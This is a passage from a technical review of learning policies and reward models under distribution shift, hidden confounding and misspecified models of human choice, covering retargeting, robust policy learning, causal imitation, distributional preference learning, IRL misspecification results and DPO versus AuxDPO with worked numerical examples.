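To lower variance, Kallus proposes deliberately shifting the training population toward the kinds of people who received a good mix of treatments in the records. He calls this retargeting. With two actions and equally noisy outcomes, the best weight for a person with characteristics $x$ is proportional to $e(x)(1-e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is the probability that past decision-makers treated such a person. A patient with a 50% chance of being treated gets about five times the weight of one with a 5% chance. If these two types of patient are equally common, retargeting cuts Kallus's measure of estimation variance by 46%.

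If the policy class contains the ideal policy, that policy is best under every weighting of the population, so retargeting does not change the procedure's target. If the class is misspecified, the procedure finds the best policy in the class for the reweighted population, which nobody chose out of interest in that population itself.

This can go badly wrong in the earlier example. Suppose group B is 60% of both the training and deployment populations, and doctors treated half of group A but only 5% of group B because they suspected harm. Because the doctors treated so few people in group B, the weights reduce that group's share to $0.0285/0.1285$, or about 22%. Treating everyone then appears to be worth 0.89 per person, when its true value is −1.

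Kallus argues that retargeting is usually worth the risk, since some unknown shift will occur anyway and retargeting can greatly reduce variance. In his simulations with a well-specified linear policy, it cut the average loss about tenfold. With a misspecified policy, it still helped in moderately sized samples, but the standard doubly robust method did slightly better in very large ones. He also used data on 43,977 unemployed people in France to choose among standard services and two intensive counselling programmes, after removing some training records to make the treatment groups less comparable. Retargeting improved the value of two standard methods by 27% and 70%, but did not change that of a third, which relied on poor outcome predictions.

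Li, Li and Luedtke (2020) replied in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* that retargeting can do worse even when the class is well-specified. Their rules treat anyone whose measurement $x$ exceeds a threshold. Finding the best threshold requires data that show a clear loss when the threshold moves, and retargeting can take weight away from the people near it. In one simulation, the treatment had no effect below $x = 0$ and outcomes there were very precise, so the weights favoured people who carried no information about the choice.

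| Simulation | Average loss, retargeted | Average loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparable treatments where the effect varies | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Noisy outcomes where the effect varies | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Good comparisons near the threshold | 0.006 | 0.053 |
| Neither weighting favoured | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Kallus (2020) replied in *Rejoinder* that nothing makes the original population especially informative about the threshold, and that the first two simulations were built to favour that population. This reply is fair when the policy class is well specified. Li and colleagues also proposed weights that account for the problem, but Kallus observed that none of the usable versions adapted to every case. In the third simulation, those versions scored 0.047 and 0.095, compared with 0.006 for plain retargeting.

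Li and colleagues also asked why the set of possible populations in robust learning should be centred on the training population if a sample from the new one is available. Suppose three types of person are equally common in training, and the middle type makes up 90% of the new population. Any set around the training population that is large enough to include the new one also includes populations with 90% of either other type, which the sample would rule out. Kallus agreed, and added that researchers still do not know when a robust objective leads to a robust policy. For instance, if the worst case lowered every policy's value by the same amount, the choice of policy would not change.

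In the same exchange, Dukes and Vansteelandt defended retargeting on practical grounds. When doctors nearly always make the same choice, they are probably right, so a new policy is most useful where they disagree. This suggests that it is safer to apply a retargeted rule only to patients doctors disagree about, and leave the others to existing practice. In the example, doctors would go on withholding the treatment from most of group B.

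### What readability costs and what it gives back

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that on tabular data with meaningful variables, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones once the analyst has prepared the data carefully. She was disputing the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She also argued on theoretical grounds that when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

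Results for policies that act over many steps also suggest that readability does not reduce performance by a fixed amount. VIPER produced decision trees that played a version of the video game Pong as well as the network they copied, using a short list of positions and speeds instead of the screen image. Kohler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, turned neural policies into small programs, including trees and linear rules. More readable programs did not always perform worse and sometimes performed better, but no type of program gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. Some of the performance gap that people attribute to trees may also come from fitting them badly, since exact optimisation improved considerably on earlier tree methods.

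These comparisons mostly test models on data like their training data, where the loss from a restriction can be deceptively small. When group B is 2% of the population, treating everyone is worth 1.9, only 3% less than the ideal rule. If group B then grows to 60%, the gap between the two rises from 0.06 to 1.8. A flexible policy may not avoid this, because a thousand training records would include only about 20 people from group B, too few to estimate the harm well if outcomes are noisy.

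People can notice such problems when a policy is readable. Blanchet and colleagues could tell from the printed tree that $\delta = 0.4$ was too cautious, because the tree assigned letters only to people born before about 1917 or living in unusually large households, and the data contained hardly any such people. Bastani and colleagues used an automatic checker on a tree for a simplified Pong and found a starting position from which the tree would lose. They traced the loss to a bad action in one region, added a question at the top of the tree to handle it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Repairing a network this way would be much harder, because no single parameter corresponds to one region of the game.

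A person reading a decision tree can spot a missing split more easily than a wrong number. A threshold of 60 years may look as reasonable as one of 70, and nothing in the tree shows which population it suits. But a doctor who knows that the treatment harms group B can see that "treat everyone" ignores this and ask for a split by group. That split raises the policy's value in the new population from −1 to 0.8 per person.

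## Variables the model does not observe

A designer can add a split by group only if the records show who belongs to each group. When the records omit a cause of the outcome, the best rule for the remaining inputs can change with the population, even if the true rule stays the same.

Suppose the outcome is $y = x + 2u$ and nobody records $u$. If $u$ rises on average by $\delta$ for each unit of $x$, the average outcome at a given $x$ is

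$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = x + 2\delta x = (1 + 2\delta)\,x.$$

Statisticians call the extra $2\delta$ omitted-variable bias. If $\delta$ is 0.5 in training, the fitted slope is 2. If $u$ falls by 0.5 per unit of $x$ in deployment, the right slope is 0. When $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, keeping a slope of 2 adds 4 to the mean squared error. If a policy starts setting $x$ without regard to $u$, $\delta$ is 0 and the right slope is 1.

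The rule $y = x + 2u$ holds throughout, so this is pure covariate shift for a model given both variables. For a model given only $x$, the correct prediction at $x = 1$ has changed from 2 to 0.

Reweighting the observed inputs cannot fix this. Suppose $x$ is distributed as before, and $u$ varies normally around its average with variance 1. The density ratio of $(x, u)$ is then $e^{-xu}$, and weighting by it would bring the fitted slope to 0. But the average of this ratio over $u$ is 1 at every $x$, so a developer who sees only $x$ gives every example a weight of 1, and the slope stays at 2. The error does not show up on held-out training data either, because a slope of 2 is the best fit there.

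### Inferring what shoppers want

The same problem affects quantities that a model infers, such as preferences. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, considers a model that uses shoppers' purchases to infer how much they value different drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the effect of temperature to another variable that varies with it, become less certain about people's preferences, or infer that people value the drinks more equally, so that chance explains more of their choices.

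Suppose 90% of shoppers choose a cold drink on warm days and 30% do on cool days. Under a logistic choice model, the value gap in favour of cold drinks is 2.2 on warm days and −0.85 on cool days. If half the days are warm, the average gap is 0.67, but 60% of all purchases are cold drinks, so a model that omits temperature fits a gap of 0.41. That model predicts the overall share of cold drinks correctly as long as half the days are warm. If 90% of days become warm, the share rises to 84%, but the model still predicts 60%.

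### Decisions by people who knew more

Policy learning from past decisions usually assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug raises survival from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones, and the two kinds of case are equally common. The records don't show severity, but doctors can see it, and they treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Survival is then 58% among treated patients and 72% among untreated ones. The drug appears to lower survival by 14 percentage points, although it raises survival by 10 points in both groups.

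*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a real case in which observational data made a harmful treatment look beneficial. An observational study of hormone replacement therapy suggested that it cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%. A parallel randomised trial had to stop the treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously more common among the women receiving it, and prescriptions later fell by 80%. One widely discussed explanation is that women who chose the therapy also had healthier habits, which the observational study had not recorded.

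Kallus and Zhou's method limits how wrong the recorded treatment probabilities can be. Let $\tilde e$ be the probability of the treatment a patient received, given the recorded variables, and let $e$ be the probability that also takes account of hidden ones. The designer assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)} \le \Gamma.$$

$\Gamma = 1$ means no hidden confounding. If $\tilde e$ is 50%, $\Gamma = 2$ allows the true probability to be anywhere from 33% to 67%. The algorithm picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice, across all sets of weights within these limits.

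### What a sensitivity bound can offer

In the example of severe and mild cases, the limits give these ranges for the drug's effect on survival, in percentage points:

| $\Gamma$ | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14 | −14 |
| 1.2 | −22 | −6 |
| 2 | −43 | +17 |

The true effect of +10 is inside the range only in the last row. With $\Gamma = 1.2$, the method would lead to withdrawing the drug even if the current practice were to treat everyone, which would cause deaths. With $\Gamma = 2$, it would keep the baseline, whether that was treating everyone or no one. More records would not narrow the range, because it reflects missing information, not sampling error.

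If the hidden confounding is within the limit and the baseline is one of the permitted policies, Kallus and Zhou prove that the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The learned policy may also be better than the baseline where the evidence is strong enough.

They tested this by learning policies from data on 48,458 women in the hormone study and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treatment, which represented the treatment's other benefits. With a small bonus, the robust method avoided the harm that ordinary policy learning caused, but did no better than treating no one. With a bonus of about 0.7 to 1, it did better than treating no one, while ordinary methods still did harm. With a larger bonus, treatment benefited nearly everyone and the robust method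 was too cautious.

The data cannot determine the right $\Gamma$. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn to see how much the treatment odds change, then asking experts whether a missing variable could matter as much. This gives the experts a sensible scale for their judgement, but a hidden variable may matter more than any recorded one.

### Samples selected on hidden traits

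A randomised trial prevents hidden confounding because chance decides who gets the treatment, but its volunteers may still differ from future patients in ways that nobody records. *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias* (Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel, 2021) shows that the density ratio then cannot be estimated from the training data, because it depends on each person's probability of entering the sample and the data contain only people who did enter.

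In *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023) allow recorded traits to affect selection into the sample in any way, but assume that hidden traits can change a person's chance of selection by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. Kallus and Zhou's limit applies to treatment instead.

In the simplest experiment, a recorded trait $x$ is spread evenly between −3 and 3. The treatment's benefit is 1.5 for people without a hidden trait. For people with it, the benefit falls by $5x$ when $x$ is positive. If a share $p$ of people have the hidden trait, the average benefit at a positive $x$ is $1.5 - 5px$. In the training data that share is 20%, so ordinary policy learning treats everyone with $x$ below 1.5. If the share rises to 90%, the best cutoff drops to 0.33. Reweighting by $x$ has no effect because the distribution of $x$ stays the same.

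Lei and colleagues compared the ordinary policy with two robust ones, both using $\Gamma = 2$. One maximises the worst-case outcome, and the other maximises the worst-case gain over treating everyone.

| Policy | Hidden trait 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Best worst-case outcome | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Best worst-case gain over treating everyone | 0.76 | −0.36 | −1.86 |

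The policy with the best worst-case outcome loses 0.05 if nothing changes and gains 0.43 if the hidden trait's share rises to 90%. That gain is not guaranteed, because $\Gamma = 2$ allows the trait to become at most twice as common, which is a share of 40%. The policy does well at 90% because its cutoff had already shifted in the right direction. The other robust policy keeps treating everyone, because any change could do harm within the limit set by $\Gamma$.

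The choice of baseline had a similar effect in a second experiment, which used the Michigan voting data to choose between sending the strongest letter and sending nothing. Lei and colleagues hid whether people had voted in 2004, and arranged the samples so that 67% of the training population had voted that year but only 18% of the test population had. Turnout was 31.1% under the ordinary policy. A robust policy that maximised worst-case turnout sent everyone the letter, and turnout was 33.8%. A policy that maximised the gain over sending nothing sent no letters at $\Gamma = 1.5$, and turnout was 26.5%.

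### Imitating an expert with private information

Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of learning to drive from drone footage. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see.

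In their simplified version, the recorded variable and the tail light are independent coin tosses, and the right action depends on both. The expert always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. To a learner that doesn't observe the tail light, the expert's actions look random, so even a perfect clone acts at random and earns 0.5 on average. No policy that ignores the light can do better.

A clone can sometimes match an expert who has information it lacks. If the driver reacts to the tail light but the light has no other influence on the reward, a clone that takes each action as often as the driver does, given the recorded variables, will earn the same reward on average. Zhang and colleagues test for this with a causal diagram, a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They delete the arrows that leave the action, then look for a set of recorded variables given which the action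 and the reward are independent. If such a set exists, cloning the expert's actions from those variables will match the expert's performance. Otherwise, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success, although the frequencies in the data sometimes can.

The test compares the clone with the expert in the expert's environment, so it does not cover later changes in how the hidden variable relates to the recorded ones. The test also depends on a correct diagram. Researchers disagree about how many imitation failures come from a policy misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions and how many come from its errors changing its later observations.

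Later methods handle longer tasks. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes information that only the expert sees from noise hidden from both expert and learner. It uses the earlier history of each demonstration to separate the effect of the inputs from the noise, and its method beat earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combines choosing suitable variables with inferring a reward from demonstrations. Its algorithms sometimes surpassed the expert in long tasks with hidden confounders, while imitation methods that ignored the causal structure learned nothing useful. These tasks were built to contain confounding, so they don't show how common it is in practice.

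### Hidden context in human preferences

The input to a reward model usually includes a prompt and two answers, but not who compared them or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. For instance, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot may be well off and prefer not to read about grants for poor students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on their comparisons would make it mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the few who need them.

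Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. The average value is 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives A a reward $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's. The model matches the 60% rate exactly, so testing it on more of these comparisons would not reveal that B has the higher average value.

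If the minority valued B at only 1.2, the comparisons would be the same, but B's average would be 0.48 and A would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the Bradley-Terry ranking is generally correct if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer's value.

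Inconsistency in people's choices can reveal some of the missing information. If each person chose according to their own Bradley-Terry model, the majority would pick A 73% of the time, while the minority would pick B 99% of the time. B would then win 56% of comparisons, so the fitted reward would rank it first.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that even this kind of data is not enough in general. They assume values between 0 and 1 and a parameter $\beta$ for how closely people's choices follow their values. When each person makes one comparison, every method has some population for which the best achievable average value is at least about $\beta/2$ times the average value the method achieves. For RLHF and DPO, this factor can be at least about $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if the policy must stay near a reference policy. For Nash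 learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no rival mix beats in a majority of comparisons, the factor stays at about $\beta/2$ with or without that constraint. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

### Which ranking the reward model learns

With more than two answers, the fitted ranking also depends on the alternatives. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. If the data cover all pairs equally, the best Bradley-Terry rewards $r$ satisfy

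$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b)$$

for every answer $a$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Answers with a larger sum on the right must have higher rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is the ranking given by the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each candidate by its average success against the others.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons. But A's average win rate against the other two answers is 60%, and B's is 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. Adding C to the data moves B above A, although nobody has changed their opinion of A or B. The majority could restore A to first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average win rate to 40%. Annotators who want to influence a model have a reason to misreport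 their preferences.

The Borda count also has advantages. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that it favours compromise answers over polarising ones. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that the fitted reward orders two answers correctly whenever their order is the same in every hidden context, so the problem is confined to answers people disagree about.

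### Detecting and modelling disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible values for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right).$$

A wide spread suggests that something missing from the inputs affects people's judgements.

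They tested the idea on a dataset in which half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The inputs explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden context. They also measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The distributional model in this table uses a set of fixed values instead of a mean and standard deviation.

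| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, lowest 1% of values | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by its lowest plausible value, since scoring by the average value did worse than the standard model. This cautious scoring suits answers that are helpful by one standard and dangerous by another, but it does not recover how strongly people feel. With only answers A and B and a 60% majority for A, the formula above still gives A the higher mean, however strongly the other 40% prefer B.

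Hidden context can also influence which prompts people write. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes medical experts who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose 80% of experts and 20% of lay users prefer the technical answer to a specialised question. If experts write 90% of such questions in training, the technical answer wins 74% of the time. If they write only 30% in deployment, it should win 38% of the time, but a reward model given only the text still predicts 74%. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the link between expertise and question, although the two groups still disagree.

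Several recent methods are meant to model the missing context. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, uses recorded characteristics to select among several sets of values. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models for hidden subgroups, with proportions that depend on the prompt. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise comparisons.

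Recording which comparisons come from the same person provides more information. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses this to learn a few basic reward functions and a set of weights for each annotator. The model can then estimate a new person's weights from only a few comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also infers a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. These methods can adapt to individual users, but a developer who wants one policy for everyone must still decide how to combine users' preferences.

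## Reward models and wrong assumptions about human choice

Datasets record what people did or which answer they picked, not what they value, so a developer has to assume how those choices depend on people's values. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such an assumption to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, and reward models for chatbots use one to infer a reward from comparisons between answers. If the assumption is wrong, the fitted reward can predict people's choices well and still misrepresent what they want.

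The table lists four common assumptions about human choice. In it, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the entropy $H$ measures how random a policy is.

| Assumption | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | The person only takes actions with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ | All mistakes |
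| Boltzmann rationality | $P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ | Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as procrastination |
| Maximum causal entropy | The policy maximises $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t (R_t + \alpha H(\pi(s_t)))\big]$ | The same mistakes, and any reason for varied behaviour other than a taste for randomness |
| Bradley-Terry | $P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$ | Any effect of the particular pair on the judgement |

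Under Boltzmann rationality, a person picks an action worth 1 more than the alternative 73% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time if $\beta = 3$. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same formula to a choice between two answers. In both models, mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows, so neither model describes someone who makes the same serious mistake every time.

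### What an observer can misunderstand about a person

Steinhardt and Evans discuss how an observer can be wrong about which actions were available to a person, what the person knew, and what the person was planning. For example, if someone walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge would infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. It may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. When learning from video, the algorithm must also determine what counts as an action. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values.

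The main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. But suppose the work has a value of $-1$, finishing brings a later reward of $3$, and Alice counts everything after today at half its value. Working today is then worth $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ to her, and working tomorrow is worth $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$. She therefore puts the task off every day until the deadline, when the only alternative is getting nothing.

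Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to the behaviour of Alice, who repeatedly put off a task before finally doing it. The first model assumed noisy optimal choice. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. Once she did the task, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. The second model allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted the future too steeply, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

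Long-term plans are hard to infer because a wrong explanation can predict behavior nearly as well as the right one. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model that assumes the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but mispredicts two days would be less accurate, at 98%. This matters when a developer uses the inferred reward to choose actions in new situations, because a policy trained on the wrong reward would give the person more boring work even if it led to no goal.

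### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors each standard assumption can tolerate. They consider a developer with unlimited data who assumes one link between reward and behaviour when the person follows another. The developer finds a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour under the assumed link. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this learned reward has the same best policies as the true reward and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

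| Assumed link | Best policies are right | Whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If the person maximises causal entropy, with any $\alpha$ |

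A wrong $\beta$ does no harm because doubling it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, and doubling every reward does not change which policies are better.

A reward model that gets only the best policies right may not be enough after a shift. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a person takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ fitted to these choices scores the best action 2.9 above the other two and gives those two equal scores. A policy trained on this reward chooses correctly as long as the best action is available. If that action is missing in deployment, the learned reward doesn't distinguish the action worth 2 from the one worth 0.

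None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions do. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had thought likely in 2023. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward about 0.5 from the true one.

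To see why, suppose a reward function gives +900 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it, which everyone must do one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the −1,000 is worth −900 on entry, so the two rewards cancel. Adding both to any reward function would therefore not change behaviour, and a developer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell whether the true reward includes them. If the person's real discount factor is 0.91, the two rewards add up to a penalty of 10 for entering the room. Rewards a thousand times larger would also cancel at 0.9, but at 0.91 they would leave a penalty of 10,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

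Small errors in the observed behaviour can do similar damage. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, while one who values B at 0.01 more picks A 49.75% of the time, so two people with opposite preferences behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever behaviour is assumed to change continuously with reward, there are reward functions with nearly opposite rankings that produce nearly identical behaviour.

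### When a better model of people gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also proved a severe worst case. For any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

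The construction makes the person behave oddly at just the actions recorded in the data. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, the action is a number between 0 and 1. For extreme values of the reward parameter, the person is a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one than the model assumes. The interval can be so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

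They then prove a bound that rules such cases out. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. On average over datasets and over the situations $s$ that the person visits,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

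Halving the divergence between the assumed and real behaviour halves the bound on squared error. The result requires a single best-fitting set of parameters and strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the parameters, curves downward by at least $c$ everywhere.

The bound on squared error depends heavily on $c$. For a logistic choice between two options with an unknown reward gap, $c$ is about 0.1 if the gap cannot exceed 2, and about 0.007 if it can reach 5. With a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.19 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this bound is 8.9, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

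The errors in their experiments were much smaller than these bounds allow. In three small grid mazes, a simulated person chose between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. Small divergences from the assumed behaviour produced only small errors in the goal's inferred value.

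Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong position for the pad. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play to the imitation policy. The final error had to be small because the imitation policy had generated the data. The improvement before that point is more informative, although the algorithm had only one number to infer.

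### Why both results can hold

The two groups' theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure error differently. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits best. This excludes the payment and charge that cancel, since any multiple of that pair fits the behaviour equally well. They also measure error as the distance between parameters, by which value gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are close even though they imply opposite choices. Skalse and Abate criticise both decisions, arguing that the best fit is rarely unique in practice and that parameter distance is a poor indicator of whether a reward is safe to optimise.

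Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee. An algorithm biased toward small or simple reward functions might never choose one that gives a reward of 900,000 for entering a room. They suggest that restricting the set of permitted reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward function.

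The hopeful result is therefore most relevant when a reward has a few parameters that the data determine well, such as the position of a landing pad. It gives less reason to trust a large reward network in unfamiliar situations. Hong and colleagues note that some new environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so they could not bound a policy's performance without knowing where it would be used.

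### How the policy class limits DPO

Instead of fitting a separate reward model, DPO treats

$$r_\pi(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

as the reward of answer $a$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength from RLHF. The rewards that DPO can represent are therefore limited to those that some permitted policy implies. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the implied reward whose predicted preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data.

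Their example with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, introduced earlier, shows how much this weighting can matter. The policy gives the three answers probabilities proportional to $(e^t, e^{-t}, 1)$ and starts from $t = 0$, where all three are equally likely. With $\beta = 10$, the implied reward gap between answers 1 and 3 is $10t$. The true gap is $2 - 1 = 1$. If the data compare only those two answers, DPO therefore sets $t = 0.1$.

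| Training | $t$ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.000 |
| DPO, answers 1 and 3 compared | 0.10 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.968 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.04 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.014 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.05 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.017 |

Answer 1 overtakes the better answer 2, and the expected reward falls below its starting value, even though every comparison followed the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards.

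RLHF avoids this if its reward model can give each answer its own score. The reward model needs some comparisons that involve answer 2, but with unlimited data even a tiny share would be enough. That share would barely change DPO's fit, because the comparisons between answers 1 and 3 would still dominate the loss. RLHF would lose its advantage if its reward model were as restricted as the policy.

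Some earlier work attributed DPO's failures to poor coverage, meaning that the reference policy rarely produces some of the answers. Here the reference policy produces each answer a third of the time, so good coverage alone does not prevent the problem. The calculation depends on a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, and on a policy far simpler than a language model. It shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

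### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implied reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers help fit the comparisons, so training does not have to distort the policy to match them. Without restrictions, they could fit all the preferences by themselves, leaving nothing for the policy to learn. AuxDPO therefore penalizes any combination of them that would change the policy RLHF would produce.

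In the example, RLHF's solution near the starting point depends only on the difference between the rewards of answers 1 and 2. AuxDPO may therefore add a number $d_1$ to both of those answers and a different number $d_3$ to answer 3. To match all the true gaps, it needs

$$20t = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10t + d_1 - d_3 = 1.$$

The solution is $t = -0.05$ and $d_1 - d_3 = 1.5$, which gives the same policy as RLHF. AuxDPO still needs some comparisons that include answer 2. Without them, $d_1 - d_3$ could account for every comparison and $t$ could take any value.

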